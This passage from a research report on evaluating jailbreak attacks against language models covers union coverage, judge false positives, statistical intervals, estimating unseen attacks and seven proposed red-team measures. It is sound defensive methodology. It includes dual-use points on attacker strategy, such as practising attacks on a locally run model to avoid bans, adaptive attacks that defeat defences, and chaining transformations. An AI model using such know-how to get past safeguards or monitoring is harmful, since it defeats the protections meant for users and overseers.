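Choosing attacks has its own drawbacks. For each request to GPT-5.2, GPT-4o's ranking used about 12,000 tokens (word fragments), more than three times as many as the attacks themselves, although about 90% of its input was cached and therefore cheaper. Thompson sampling needs no extra model, but it can succeed less often early on while it explores. *Red-Bandit* (Ziakas, Loo and colleagues, 2025) used a bandit algorithm to choose among ten styles of attack on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. With one attempt per request, it succeeded on 30% of requests, compared with 48% for a rival method. With ten attempts, it succeeded on 93%, compared with 82% for the rival. Successes were counted by keyword matching, and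 the two methods also wrote their prompts differently, so the comparison only roughly illustrates how exploring can reduce early success.

Failed attempts can also expose the attacker to detection. Even at an ASR of 85%, practising on 9,036 requests would produce about 1,350 failures. If each failure carried a 1% chance of a ban, only 37% of accounts would survive the first hundred failures. Practising on a locally run model avoids bans, so defenders can't rely on monitoring to stop an attacker from learning this way.

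Monitoring is more useful once the attacker turns to the real target, because even with the best selector in the study, a developer had more than one failed attempt per request to notice on average. With up to five attempts per request on GPT-5.2, ordering attacks by past success rate led to an average of 1.83 failures per request. Combining GPT-4o's ranking with the results so far reduced this to 1.60, and under Backtranslation the same change reduced it from 2.77 to 2.04.

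## Errors that grow with the number of attacks

A judge sometimes counts a harmless response as a successful attack, an error called a false positive. The measures in the preceding sections do not correct for these errors. Under union coverage, each added attack is another chance for one to occur.

### How false positives add up

Suppose a model never complies, and the judge wrongly counts a share f of its responses as successes. If the errors are independent, the chance that the judge makes none on a request over m attacks is (1 − f)^m. The expected union coverage is therefore

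1 − (1 − f)^m.

With f = 2% and 36 attacks, this is 52%, even though no attack worked. On 100 requests, the highest ASR for any single attack would be about 5% or 6%, so a tester would also report a union gap of more than 45 points.

Several teams have compared judges with human labels. Timm and colleagues labelled 600 responses by hand and found that their judge, which combines three automated scores, had a false-positive rate of 2.3% overall and 7.6% for chemical threats. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six published judges on two sets of labelled responses. The lowest false-positive rates were 5.8% and 3.9%, both from JADES, which splits a request into weighted sub-questions and scores the answer to each. In an older test, Chao and colleagues measured false-positive rates of 11.6% for the language model Llama-3-70B and 26.8% for HarmBench's classifier.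 The table shows the union coverage that each rate would produce, if errors were independent, on a model that never complies.

| Judge | False-positive rate | 12 attacks | 36 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three automated scores | 2.3% | 24% | 57% |
| JADES, second set | 3.9% | 38% | 76% |
| JADES, first set | 5.8% | 51% | 88% |
| Llama-3-70B | 11.6% | 77% | 99% |
| HarmBench classifier | 26.8% | 98% | over 99.9% |

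Real evaluations probably do better than this, because the labelled sets contain unusually many hard cases. For two of their four models, Timm and colleagues deliberately labelled as many apparent successes as failures. Mu's second set leaves out refusals. Plain refusals are easy to judge, and they make up most of a robust model's responses.

Judges' errors are also correlated, which slows the growth. If the judge misreads every response to the same 2% of requests and no others, union coverage stays at 2% however many attacks the tester adds. In a less extreme case, the judge has a 20% false-positive rate on a tenth of the requests and makes no errors on the rest. The average is still 2%, but 36 attacks bring union coverage to only about 10%. At the same average error rate, independent errors spread evenly over requests produce more false coverage than errors concentrated on a few.

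Missed successes affect the ASR of a union of attacks less than that of a single attack. The judge used by Timm and colleagues missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks, which would lower a single attack's ASR considerably. But if three attacks break the same request and the judge's misses are independent, it misses all three only about 1% of the time. Adding attacks therefore tends to reduce the error from missed successes while increasing the error from false positives.

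### The 43% union on Llama-3.1-8B

In the encoding study by Maple and colleagues, 36 configurations of one attack together succeeded on 43 of 100 requests on Llama-3.1-8B. Only 12 of the configurations had any successes. A false-positive rate of about 4.6% in each of those 12 would be enough to produce the full 43%, since 1 − 0.954^12 is 43%.

The judge's error rate can't have been the same for all 36 configurations. A uniform rate of about 1.6% would have explained the union, but it would also have produced around 37 false positives in the 2,400 responses from the other 24 configurations, and there were none. Those 24 changed at least half of the alphabet, so the model may mostly have refused or written nonsense, which the judge could easily reject. The 12 with successes left 18 or all 26 letters unchanged, and their responses were probably more readable and harder to judge.

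A uniform error rate across the 12 configurations doesn't fit the results well either. A 4.6% rate would produce about 55 successes in 1,200 responses, but the study recorded 97. Two configurations also had ASRs of 17%, which a 4.6% rate would almost never produce. The successes covered only 43% of the requests, whereas independent successes at the recorded ASRs would have covered about 64%. Some requests evidently made the model easier to jailbreak or its responses easier to misjudge, and the published figures don't show which.

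Human labels could show how often HarmBench's classifier is wrong, but Maple and colleagues report no manual check of its verdicts. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit with more than 6,000 human labels, gives some reason to worry about this combination of judge and model. In a test on equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the classifier was right about only 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's responses to plain requests, while guessing would have achieved 50%. However, the sample contained only responses that another judge had already marked as harmful, so the classifier's accuracy on all responses should be much higher. A false-positive rate of a few percent is plausible and would be enough to account for a large part of the 43%.

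### When errors differ between attacks

Different attacks produce different kinds of response, and a judge may handle some of them worse than others. For example, the translation attack that Nguyen and colleagues tested scored 96.0% under keyword matching but only 2.7% under the criteria of StrongREJECT, a scoring method from 2024. A judge using StrongREJECT first decides whether the response is a refusal, which scores 0. Otherwise it rates how convincing and how specific the response is, each from 1 to 5, and calculates

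score = (convincing + specific − 2) / 8.

Nguyen and colleagues counted a score above 0.5 as a success, so two ratings of 3 fall just short of the threshold. They used the language model Qwen3-30B as the judge, and nobody had checked its verdicts against independent human labels in this setting. The judge is also instructed to give the higher rating when unsure, which makes false positives more likely.

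Neither of the team's other two procedures was consistently more lenient than StrongREJECT. A trained classifier gave the translation attack 62.7%, but gave 0% to an attack that nests requests in layers of fiction, which StrongREJECT gave 37.3%. The procedures differ partly in how they define success, so a disagreement doesn't by itself prove that one is wrong.

In a separate test, the team sent each of 50 unchanged requests to Llama 2 7B, a model from 2023, 100 times. With one response per request, none had succeeded under any procedure. After 100, the ASR was 100% under keyword matching, 80% under the classifier and 50% under StrongREJECT. Keyword matching is especially unreliable with so many responses. If each response had only a 5% chance of lacking a refusal phrase, independently of the others, keyword matching would count more than 99% of requests as successes after 100 tries. One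 of the researchers read the responses informally and estimated the real ASR at about 42%, so many requests did succeed with repetition, but far fewer than keyword matching counted.

If the judge's error rate differs between attacks, the attacks can look complementary when they aren't. Suppose attacks A and B both break the same 20% of requests, so neither adds to the other. The judge detects every real success, but it also marks 2% of A's failures and 20% of B's failures as successes.

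| | True | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| ASR of A | 20% | 21.6% |
| ASR of B | 20% | 36% |
| Union coverage | 20% | 37.3% |
| Marginal contribution of A | 0 | 1.3 points |
| Marginal contribution of B | 0 | 15.7 points |

Attack B appears to be the best single attack and by far the most valuable addition, but only because the judge misclassifies its responses more often. An attack's marginal contribution comes from requests where every other attack has failed, and these are also the only requests where a false positive adds to union coverage. Requests that only one attack seems to break are therefore likely to contain more than their share of errors. Shapley values have the same problem because they give more credit for rare successes.

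The judge's errors can also distort comparisons between models, even if it is equally accurate on both. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models each have a true ASR of 50%, and the judge classifies about 80% of each model's responses correctly. But it makes different kinds of errors on the two models, so their expected measured ASRs are 46% and 60%. Testers therefore need to report the judge's false positives and missed successes separately for each attack and model, not just its overall accuracy.

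### How much depends on the choice of requests

The measured attack success rate (ASR) has sampling error even with a perfect judge, because another 100 requests would have given a somewhat different result. In *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations*, Machado, Macedo and colleagues (2025) reviewed 40 papers on evaluating language model safety and found that only 10% used statistical methods to analyse ASR in more depth. Even fewer used methods that allow for variation in ASR.

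For a share p of n requests, a standard choice is the Wilson interval, which Timm and colleagues also use. With z = 1.96, its 95% limits are

[p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n).

For 43 of 100 requests, this gives an interval of about 34% to 53%. The interval assumes that the 100 are a random sample of the requests that matter. It reflects only the uncertainty from sampling requests, not judge errors or differences in responses between runs.

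The union gap is also a share of requests, those that the best attack fails to break but another attack breaks. On Llama-3.1-8B it was 26 of 100, with an interval of about 18 to 35 points if we treat the best attack as fixed. Small marginal contributions are much less certain relative to their size. If an attack breaks one request in 100 that no other attack breaks, the interval for its contribution is 0.2% to 5.4%, so ranking attacks by differences of one or two requests makes little sense.

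Measures such as the Shapley value have no simple formula for their uncertainty, but testers can use a bootstrap:

1. Draw n requests at random from the n in the success table, with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. Keep each request's whole row, including repeated attempts, and recalculate every measure.
3. Repeat this about 10,000 times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

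Testers should draw whole rows. Drawing each attack's results separately would lose track of which attacks break the same requests, and union coverage would come out as if the attacks were independent. If the set contains groups of near-identical requests, testers should draw whole groups, since ten versions of one question provide much less information than ten different questions. A bootstrap also can't produce outcomes that are missing from the sample. An attack with no successes in the table has none in any redrawn table, so its calculated range contains only zero, although with 100 requests a true success rate of up to about 4% is still plausible by the Wilson formula.

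### Choosing and scoring on the same requests

When testers try many attacks, the one with the highest measured ASR usually has a lower true ASR. Suppose 30 attacks all have a true ASR of 20%, and testers try each on 100 requests. If the results are independent, the highest measured ASR will be about 28% on average, because some attacks will score above 20% by chance and testers are picking the highest score. On new requests, the expected ASR of the chosen attack is still 20%.

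Selecting the attack with the highest measured ASR inflates the best single ASR and so makes the union gap look smaller, whereas false positives usually make it look larger. The coverage of all 30 attacks isn't affected, because it involves no selection. But if testers use the greedy rule to choose five of the 30, they will favour attacks that succeeded by chance on different requests, and the coverage of those five will be too high. Tuning attack configurations on the final requests inflates their results in the same way.

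Choosing jailbreaks on one set of requests and scoring them on another avoids selection bias. Timm and colleagues did this for part of their search for universal jailbreaks. They first tried 1,500 jailbreaks on eight requests per domain and kept those that worked on at least four. They then tested the remaining jailbreaks on 24 different requests and kept those that worked on at least half. A jailbreak with a true ASR of 30% would pass the first test by luck about 19% of the time, but the second only 3% of the time. The final test used all 72 requests in the domain, including the 32 from the earlier rounds, so a slight bias may remain.

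With only 100 requests, splitting them in half makes the interval about 40% wider. Testers can recover some of the lost precision by splitting the requests at random many times, choosing attacks on one half and scoring them on the other each time, and averaging the scores. A bootstrap can't replace the split, even if testers choose the best attack again in each redrawn table, because they still choose and score it on the same requests.

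### Checking and correcting the union

Testers can make the best use of limited human labour by reading the responses to requests that only one attack appears to break. These are the cases where a single error changes union coverage, and there are usually few of them. In the test of eleven attacks on a small Qwen model, for example, the code attack was the only one to succeed on 17 of 100 requests. Reviewers shouldn't know which attack produced a response, and at least some responses should get two independent labels. Timm and colleagues had two people label a fifth of their sample, then rechecked every disagreement between the judge and the humans without seeing the earlier labels.

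Reviewers should also read a random sample of the remaining successes, because a judge may misread every response to a particular request. Adding more automated judges helps less. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, judges that agreed almost unanimously were still wrong on several requests, and one judge's accuracy fell from 54% overall to 17% on responses that all the other judges misjudged.

A second check is to rerun a successful attack and require it to succeed again. The same audit recommends collecting several positive verdicts per request instead of stopping at the first. If half of a judge's positive verdicts are correct, independently of each other, there is a 75% chance that at least one of two is correct and a 94% chance that at least one of four is. Allowing for false positives can make a large difference for attacks that make many attempts. On the small model Gemma-3-1B, Best-of-N had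 the highest ASR of the attacks tested before this correction and the lowest afterwards.

Requiring an attack to succeed twice on a request before counting it discards some real successes. If an attack has a 10% chance of breaking a request, one further attempt will confirm a real success only 10% of the time. Ten further attempts will confirm it 65% of the time, but with a judge that has a 2% false-positive rate, they would also wrongly confirm 18% of the judge's earlier errors. Testers should therefore report unrepeated successes separately and have someone read them, rather than delete them. Repeating an attack also doesn't expose errors when the judge always misclassifies a certain kind of response.

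The third remedy is to correct the results using the judge's measured error rates. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula from medical statistics. If s is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, then

corrected rate = (reported rate − f) / (s − f).

For union coverage, f and s must describe the verdict on a whole request after all the attacks. This example assumes that the judge detects every request that the encoding attack truly broke on Llama-3.1-8B, and that its errors are independent across the 12 configurations with successes. Correcting for a false-positive rate of 1% per response would then lower coverage from 43% to 36%, and correcting for a rate of 2% would lower it to 27%. At the 2% rate, correcting both coverage and the best single ASR would reduce the union gap from 26 points to about 12.

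The correction becomes less reliable as testers add attacks. Suppose they find four false positives among 200 harmless responses, a rate of 2% with an interval from 0.8% to 5.0%. Over 36 independent attacks, false coverage on a model that never complies could then be anywhere from about 25% to 84%. As *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out, the correction is unstable when s − f is small, and for a union this difference shrinks with every added attack. With dozens of attacks, having people label every response to a random sample of requests is better than extrapolating from the error rate on single responses.

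The corrected figure needs an interval that includes uncertainty about the judge. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) describes a suitable bootstrap, used there to study peer review. In each of 10,000 rounds, the researchers resampled whole papers, drew new error rates for the judge from the range supported by their labelled sample, and then applied the correction. Testers could do the same but resample requests instead of papers. The method assumes that the judge's error rates are constant across the data, so testers who combine very different attacks should measure the rates separately for each family of attacks.

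## Attacks that the tested set leaves out

Even if testers corrected every judge error, union coverage would count only the attacks they ran. An attacker with the same access and budget could run the same portfolio, so the portfolio's expected coverage is a lower bound on what such an attacker could achieve. The attacker may do better by inventing a new attack, combining known ones, or designing an attack to beat a particular defence.

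### New attacks and attacks fitted to a defence

Test sets also leave out attacks that already exist. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) uses 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced red-teamers rather than academic papers. The sources include Anthropic's bug bounty programme and the British and American government AI safety institutes. A tester who worked only from the academic literature would probably miss most of these jailbreaks. Fixed test sets make results comparable, but a red team should also look for new failures, as *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) argues.

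An attacker can also study a defence before attacking it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested adaptive attacks on 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The attacks had success rates above 90% against most of the defences, although the original evaluations had reported near-zero rates for most of the 12.

Testing a model on more known attacks doesn't establish how it handles other attacks if the developer has trained it on the known ones. Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse harmful requests that use any of thirty public attacks, and union coverage over those thirty falls from 60% to 3%. The drop could mean that the model has become better at recognising harmful requests in general, or only that it has learned to recognise those thirty attacks. A portfolio of 300 attacks would have the same weakness if all 300 were in the training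 data, so a handful of attacks that the developer has never seen could be more informative.

### Combinations of known attacks

In *Compositional Jailbreaking*, Bugnot, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested whether simple attacks become stronger when applied one after another. They tried all 132 ordered pairs of 12 transformations on 520 AdvBench requests. The targets were three older models: deepseek-chat, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo. They counted a pair as successful if its ASR was higher than that of either transformation alone and both transformations survived in the final prompt often enough to measure.

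Between 5% and 14% of the 132 pairs passed this test, depending on the model, or about 7 to 18 pairs. No pair improved on its parts on all three models.

About half of the pairs failed because one transformation too often erased the other. Of the remaining pairs, roughly 10% to 28% succeeded, meaning that the pair had a higher ASR than either transformation alone. Two weak transformations could succeed as a pair and still be much weaker than the strongest single transformation, which had an ASR of 47% to 70%, while most of the others were below 20%. The comparison is also somewhat uneven, because a pair's ASR includes only the requests on which both transformations survived, while a single transformation's ASR includes all 520 requests.

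Union coverage depends more on which requests the pairs break than on their success rates, but Bugnot and colleagues compared only success rates. Suppose that, in a set of ten requests, one attack breaks requests 1 to 5, another breaks 6 to 8, and their combination breaks only 9 and 10. The combination has the lowest ASR of the three, but it raises coverage from 80% to 100%. A finding that most pairs are no stronger than the attacks they combine therefore doesn't show that combinations add little to a portfolio.

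Testers also cannot run every combination. Twelve transformations make 1,320 ordered triples, and Timm and colleagues' building blocks make over 100 million combinations. Bugnot and colleagues chained their transformations mechanically, without searching for pairs that worked well together. A skilled attacker would probably do better, as Timm and colleagues' expert outperformed random combinations.

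### The accumulation curve

Testers can't run every attack, so it would help to estimate how much they have missed. They can start with the accumulation curve, which shows how coverage rises as attacks are added. A curve for a single order can be misleading, because coverage rises quickly if the strongest attack comes first and slowly if it comes last. Averaging over all orders removes this effect.

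Testers don't need to list the orders. If k(i) of the m attacks break request i, the average coverage of t attacks is

average over i of {1 − C(m − k(i), t) / C(m, t)},

where C(m, t) is the number of ways to choose t attacks from m. The fraction is the chance that a random choice of t attacks includes none that break the request. In the ten-request example, where attacks A, B, C and D together break nine requests, the curve is as follows.

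| Number of attacks | Average coverage | Gain from the last attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40 points |
| 2 | 66.7% | 26.7 points |
| 3 | 82.5% | 15.8 points |
| 4 | 90% | 7.5 points |

More attacks of a similar kind would probably break more requests if the curve is still rising steeply at the end, but probably not if it has flattened.

The last gain is the average of the four attacks' marginal contributions. For three of the requests, exactly one attack works, so the contributions add up to three requests and average 0.75 requests, or 7.5 percentage points.

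### Estimating the unseen from what appears once

The same reasoning underlies the Good–Turing estimator. If an ecologist catches n insects and f₁ species appear exactly once, the estimated chance that the next insect belongs to a new species is f₁/n. This is because if the ecologist removes one insect at random from the catch, the chance that its species is missing from the rest is exactly f₁/n. The next insect should have about the same chance of belonging to a species not yet caught.

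*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied this idea to fuzzing, which tests software by running it on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. An input corresponds to an insect, and a path through the program's code to a species. In one test on a program that reads images, the fuzzer had run 63.6 million inputs after 12 hours, and 447 paths had come up only once. The estimated chance that the next input would reveal a new path was therefore about 7 in a million. After 24 hours, the estimate was below one in a million.

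Ecologists also estimate how many species exist in total. A common method, the Chao estimator, adds approximately f₁²/(2f₂) to the number already found, where f₁ and f₂ are the numbers of species seen exactly once and exactly twice. By this method, the fuzzer had found about 78% of the paths within its reach after 12 hours and 98% after 24. After a week, it had found 5,392 of an estimated 5,408 paths.

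Böhme also describes a version for inputs that can each reveal several species. Its data table has a row for each species and a column for each input, like a success table with a row for each request and a column for each attack. In the ten-request example, three requests are broken by exactly one attack and five by exactly two, so the Chao estimate is 9 + 3²/(2 × 5), or 9.9 breakable requests. Unlike an ecologist, a tester knows the upper limit, which here is the ten requests in the set.

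### Attackers do not sample at random

These calculations treat the tested attacks as random draws from those an attacker might use, but testers take them from papers, which often contain variations on attacks that already work. Suppose a tester tries twenty similar role-play attacks, all of which break the same 40 requests out of 100. No request is broken by exactly one attack, so the estimated gain from another is zero. That may be right for a twenty-first role-play attack, but it would be wrong for an encoding attack that breaks 15 other requests.

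Near-copies also make a portfolio look more complete than it is. Adding an exact copy of C to the ten-request example leaves only one request that exactly one attack breaks. The estimated gain from another attack drops from 0.75 requests to 0.2, although the copy gives the tester no new information.

Böhme makes a similar point by analogy with ecology. A survey of the world's rainforests that left out Madagascar would miss the many species that live only there. Estimates for a fuzzer likewise apply only to inputs it can generate. Even for those inputs, the estimates can be wrong for a while. About six hours into the image test, the number of paths seemed to be levelling off near 3,000, but then it rose sharply.

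The estimates also assume that the chance of finding each species stays roughly constant. Böhme's fuzzer broke this assumption by building on inputs that had revealed new paths, but the error shrank as discoveries became rarer. On six programs, forecasts of the number of paths were within 2% of the true number from 18 hours onwards. Böhme warns that the method doesn't apply to tools designed to find something new with every input. An attacker who designs attacks for the requests that remain unbroken is closer to such a tool than to a random sampler, so the estimate will tend to be too low.

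*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) presents a related method for ordinary use of AI systems. The method gives an upper bound on the chance that the next session will reveal a new kind of failure, and developers can check the bound after every session without invalidating it. In simulations that drew on about 5,000 real coding-agent sessions, it took an average of 3,045 sessions to bring the bound below 10%.

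Developers can use this method even if their test tasks differ from what users will ask for, as long as they know how much more common each task will be in real use than in testing, and this ratio has an upper limit. An attack that nobody has thought of has no chance of appearing in a test, so reweighting the results can't account for it. Li and colleagues point out that the problem would be hopeless if the chance of a new failure could change arbitrarily from one session to the next. A new attack could cause such a change.

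### Related methods in red-teaming

Red-teamers have used some of these ideas for language models, but estimates of what they missed seem to be rare. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) plots discovery curves, which show how the share of harmful requests that have succeeded rises as testers try more strategies. Each is an accumulation curve for one order of strategies, so averaging over orders would make the curves easier to compare. *ASPIRE* (2026) uses a diversity index from ecology, but only to describe exploits already found. *SCARCE* (2026) estimates how often jailbreaks would occur across many deployed models. Users of the method have to choose what share of use is adversarial, because even about 2,000 requests were too few to model real behaviour.

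Good–Turing may be better suited to public bug bounties, where many people choose their own attacks. It would estimate the chance that the next successful submission uses a new mechanism as the share of successful submissions whose mechanism appeared only once. If there were 12 of these among 200 successful submissions, the estimate would be 6%. It would apply only to people like the participants, and it would be too low if participants copied one another.

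The result would also depend on how finely testers divided the mechanisms. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (*Blind-Spot Mass*, 2026) used related methods to look for gaps in data from wearable sensors. When they divided the same data into 78 types of situation instead of 14, the share of situations with too little data rose. Similarly, a tester who counted role play as twenty mechanisms instead of one would probably report a higher chance of finding something new.

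### Holding out a whole family

A stricter test is to leave out one whole attack family at a time. Testers calculate union coverage without the family, add the family back, and record how many more requests are covered. They repeat this for every family. In the ten-request example, suppose A and B belong to one family and C and D are each the only member of theirs.

| Family left out | Coverage without it | Gain from adding it |
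|---|---|---|
| A and B | 50% | 40 points |
| C | 70% | 20 points |
| D | 80% | 10 points |

The average gain is 23 points, about three times the 7.5 points from leaving out one attack at a time. Leaving out only A or only B changes nothing, because the remaining attacks still break the same requests. But someone who had never thought of the family that A and B belong to would be missing both.

A single attack can also add a lot to union coverage. In Zhang and colleagues' test of eleven attacks, union coverage would have been 17 points lower without the code attack. Spreading those 17 points over all eleven attacks gives only about 1.5 points each, which hides the code attack's effect. Testers should therefore report the gain from each family, especially the largest gain, as well as the average.

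Testers can do this with a success table they already have, but the result doesn't show whether a defence works against attacks its developer didn't anticipate. To test that, the developer would have to keep one family of attacks out of training and tuning and use it only in the final test. Dai and colleagues likewise separate the attacks that an image classifier's defender knows about from those that appear in testing. OpenAI's test of GPT-6 Astra is a step in this direction because half its prompts came from an attacker model not used in training, but that model may still use familiar kinds of attack.

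Suppose two models both have union coverage of 10% on four attack families that their developers trained on. Adding a fifth family, which neither developer used, raises coverage to 12% on one model and 45% on the other, a difference that testing on the first four would have missed. An outside tester usually can't know whether a developer trained on a published family, so attacks that the tester has kept private are better for measuring robustness to attacks the developer didn't train on. Developers could also retrain the model several times, leaving out a different family each time and testing on it. This would be expensive for a frontier model but more practical for a small filter that screens its inputs.

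Adding a held-out family to the portfolio increases the number of attempts, so testers should compare its gain with the gain from making the same number of extra attempts with the other families. The result also depends on how testers define families. If two families are really versions of the same attack, holding out one will make the portfolio look more complete than it is.

The average gain is based on only about seven families, so it is a rough guide to what the next one might add. A new family similar to the tested ones would probably add somewhat less than the average, because it would join a larger portfolio. A family designed for the requests that no tested attack has broken could add much more.

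## A proposed set of measures for red-team reports

Any single number in a red-team report will mislead readers about some kinds of attacker. I propose the seven measures below to cover the main cases. They combine ideas from the preceding sections and are not an existing standard, and nobody has tried them as a set.

Other researchers have already proposed some parts of this set. Maple and colleagues want any study of an adjustable attack to list the configurations it tested and report each one's ASR, the best and mean ASRs, the VSM and union coverage. Nguyen and colleagues list the records that others would need to check and repeat an evaluation. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) cites a paper from the same year on a "Shapley-based evaluation of jailbreak contributions", so using Shapley values for jailbreaks isn't new either.

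The FAR.AI Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which Timm and colleagues published with their leaderboard, is probably the closest thing to an existing standard. A model meets it if no known or easily discovered version of certain common jailbreaks reliably produces usable help with cyberattacks or weapons that could cause mass casualties. The measures proposed here describe how much an attacker could achieve with different numbers of attempts and different attacks, without setting a pass mark.

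### The seven measures

In the table, U(S) is the share of requests on which at least one attack in S succeeds. B is the number of attempts per request that the whole portfolio uses. R(B) is the equal-budget baseline, which is the share of requests on which the best single attack succeeds when it also gets B attempts per request.

| Measure | Formula | Question it answers | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
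| Best single ASR | ASR on one half of the requests, for the attack with the highest ASR on the other half | How often does one well-chosen attack work? | Success table |
| Coverage curve | U(b) = share of requests broken within the first b attempts, for b = 1 to B | How much does an attacker gain by continuing to try? | Every attempt, in a stated order |
| Gap over the baseline | U(B) − R(B) | Do different attacks achieve more than extra attempts with one? | Extra runs of the strongest attacks |
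| Coverage after patching | U(all attacks except the r with the highest ASRs), for r = 1, 2 and 3 | What would blocking the best attacks achieve? | Success table |
| Shapley value by family | (1/n) × sum over broken requests of z(i,F) / k(i) | Which mechanisms account for the coverage? | Success table and a list of families |
| Held-out family | U(all) − U(all except family F) | How much would testers miss if they didn't know about F? | A family that the developer hasn't trained on |
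| Severity-weighted versions | Replace each average over requests with [sum of w(i) × x(i)] / [sum of w(i)] | Is the model weakest where the harm would be greatest? | A weight for each request |

In the Shapley formula, z(i,F) is 1 if any attack in family F breaks request i, and k(i) is the number of families that break it. In the last row, w(i) is the weight of request i, and x(i) is its result under whichever measure the tester is weighting.

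*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used a coverage curve to compare single attacks. It allowed most of its 11 attacks up to 100 responses per request and reported the ASR after each response. On Llama-3.1-8B, a model from 2024, a tree search had a higher ASR than Best-of-N after five responses (60.5% against 43.5%) but a lower one after 100 (91.5% against 96.0%). Testers can use the same curve for a portfolio if they report the order in which they tried the attacks.

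Coverage after patching is a rough forecast because it assumes that the developer blocks an attack completely and changes nothing else about the model. A real patch might also stop similar attacks, or miss other versions of the attack it targets. Maple and colleagues warn that patching only the configuration with the highest published ASR can leave those other versions working.

Severity weights measure how bad it would be if a request succeeded, not how fully the model complied. A partial answer to a grave request can matter more than a complete answer to a minor one. Nguyen and colleagues recommend keeping severity and compliance separate, because a combined score can hide which of them changed.

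### Two models, two rankings

Suppose testers run four attacks, each from a different family, once on each of 100 requests. The attacks take the same resources, and repeating one always gives the same result. On model X, the attacks break 30, 28, 25 and 20 requests, and each weaker attack breaks only requests that all the stronger ones also break. On model Y, they break 25, 22, 20 and 15 requests, and no two attacks break the same one. The testers try the attacks in order of ASR, highest first.

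| Measure | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Best single ASR | 30% | 25% |
| Coverage after 1, 2, 3 and 4 attempts | 30%, 30%, 30%, 30% | 25%, 47%, 67%, 82% |
| Gap over the equal-budget baseline | 0 points | 57 points |
| Coverage after patching the best 1, 2 and 3 attacks | 28%, 25%, 20% | 57%, 35%, 15% |
| Shapley values, strongest attack first | 10.2, 8.2, 6.7, 5.0 points | 25, 22, 20, 15 points |
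| Coverage added by each family if held out | 2, 0, 0, 0 points | 25, 22, 20, 15 points |

Y looks safer by best single ASR, but X looks much safer by union coverage. An attacker with one attempt per request would break more requests on X, while an attacker with two or more would break more on Y.

Blocking the best attack on X lowers coverage by only 2 points, because the other three attacks break almost all the same requests. X's developer would do better to find out why those 30 requests are vulnerable. Blocking the best attack on Y lowers coverage by 25 points, but Y's developer would have to block three attacks to get below the 30% that X has with no patches. Once both developers have blocked three attacks, Y is again safer, with 15% coverage to X's 20%.

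With only 100 requests, the difference in best single ASR could easily be due to chance. The 95% Wilson intervals are about 22% to 40% for X and 18% to 34% for Y. The difference in union coverage is much clearer, because Y's interval is about 73% to 88% and X's is still 22% to 40%.

The table assumes that testers already know the best attack from other requests. If they had to choose it on half of the 100 requests and score it on the other half, the score would average about 30% on X but only about 20% on Y. Y's top three attacks are so close that testers would often choose the wrong one from a random half. An attack chosen because many of its successes fell in one half also has fewer in the other. With so few requests, it is better to choose the best attack on separate pilot requests.

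The gap over the baseline is correct only if repeating an attack never helps. If success were partly luck, four attempts with the best attack could break from 30% to 76% of the requests on X, and from 25% to 68% on Y. Using different attacks would still beat repeating the best one by at least 14 points on Y, but could do up to 46 points worse on X. Testers can measure the actual gap only by running the baseline.

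Severity weights can reverse the ranking again. Suppose ten of the 100 requests are far more dangerous than the rest and get a weight of 10, while the others get 1. If every attack breaks all ten on X and none breaks any of them on Y, weighted union coverage is 63% on X and 43% on Y. Y is then the safer model by this measure, although attackers can break 82 of the 100 requests on it.

### How someone could game the measures

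All seven measures depend on choices that testers could make to get the result they want. Developers testing their own models usually want low numbers, while a company that sells red-teaming or filters may want high ones.

The easiest way to lower the best single ASR is to run strong attacks badly, with poor settings or too few attempts. Testers could also repeat the random split until they get a low score. To prevent both problems, they should tune each attack on separate requests, or at least use its published settings, and average the score over many splits.

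A coverage curve starts lower if weak attacks come first. On model Y, trying the attacks from weakest to strongest would give 15% coverage after one attempt instead of 25%, although both orders end at 82%. Testers should therefore order the attacks by their ASR on pilot requests, before seeing the final results.

An attack can also seem to need little effort if it moves work to another model. In the tests by He and colleagues, an attack that rewrites requests and nests them in ordinary tasks needed only 3.9 responses from the target on average, but it could call its attacker model many times before sending anything to the target. They use responses from the target as the main budget, because every attack needs them and outsiders can count them even for closed models, and they report calls to the attacker model separately. I think this is better than combining everything into one total, because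 the two resources limit attackers in different ways; a rate limit or a ban, for example, restricts only the use of the target.

Testers can push the gap over the equal-budget baseline in either direction, which is unusual for a measure. A weak baseline, such as sending one failed prompt repeatedly, makes the gap too wide. Adding useless attacks to the portfolio makes it too narrow, because each one gives the baseline another attempt. A baseline attack with a 10% chance of success per attempt on every request would break 34% of requests in four attempts, but 88% in twenty. Adding sixteen useless attacks to four useful ones could therefore make the portfolio look no better than the baseline. Reporting U(b) − R(b) at every point on the curve solves this second problem if the useless attacks come last, because the gap after four attempts stays the same.

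Near-copies of an attack distort the patching measure. If testers added a near-copy of the best attack on model Y, coverage after one patch would be 82% instead of 57%, because the near-copy would still work. Removing whole families of attacks is safer, as is reporting coverage both after removing single attacks and after removing families.

Timm and colleagues handled a similar problem when they estimated how much it costs to find a universal jailbreak. They compared the building blocks of each pair of jailbreaks and discounted jailbreaks that overlapped. By their formula, ten equally good jailbreaks with an overlap of 0.5 between every pair count as only about 1.8 distinct ones. That method needs no success table, but jailbreaks with different building blocks can still succeed on the same requests, which a success table shows directly.

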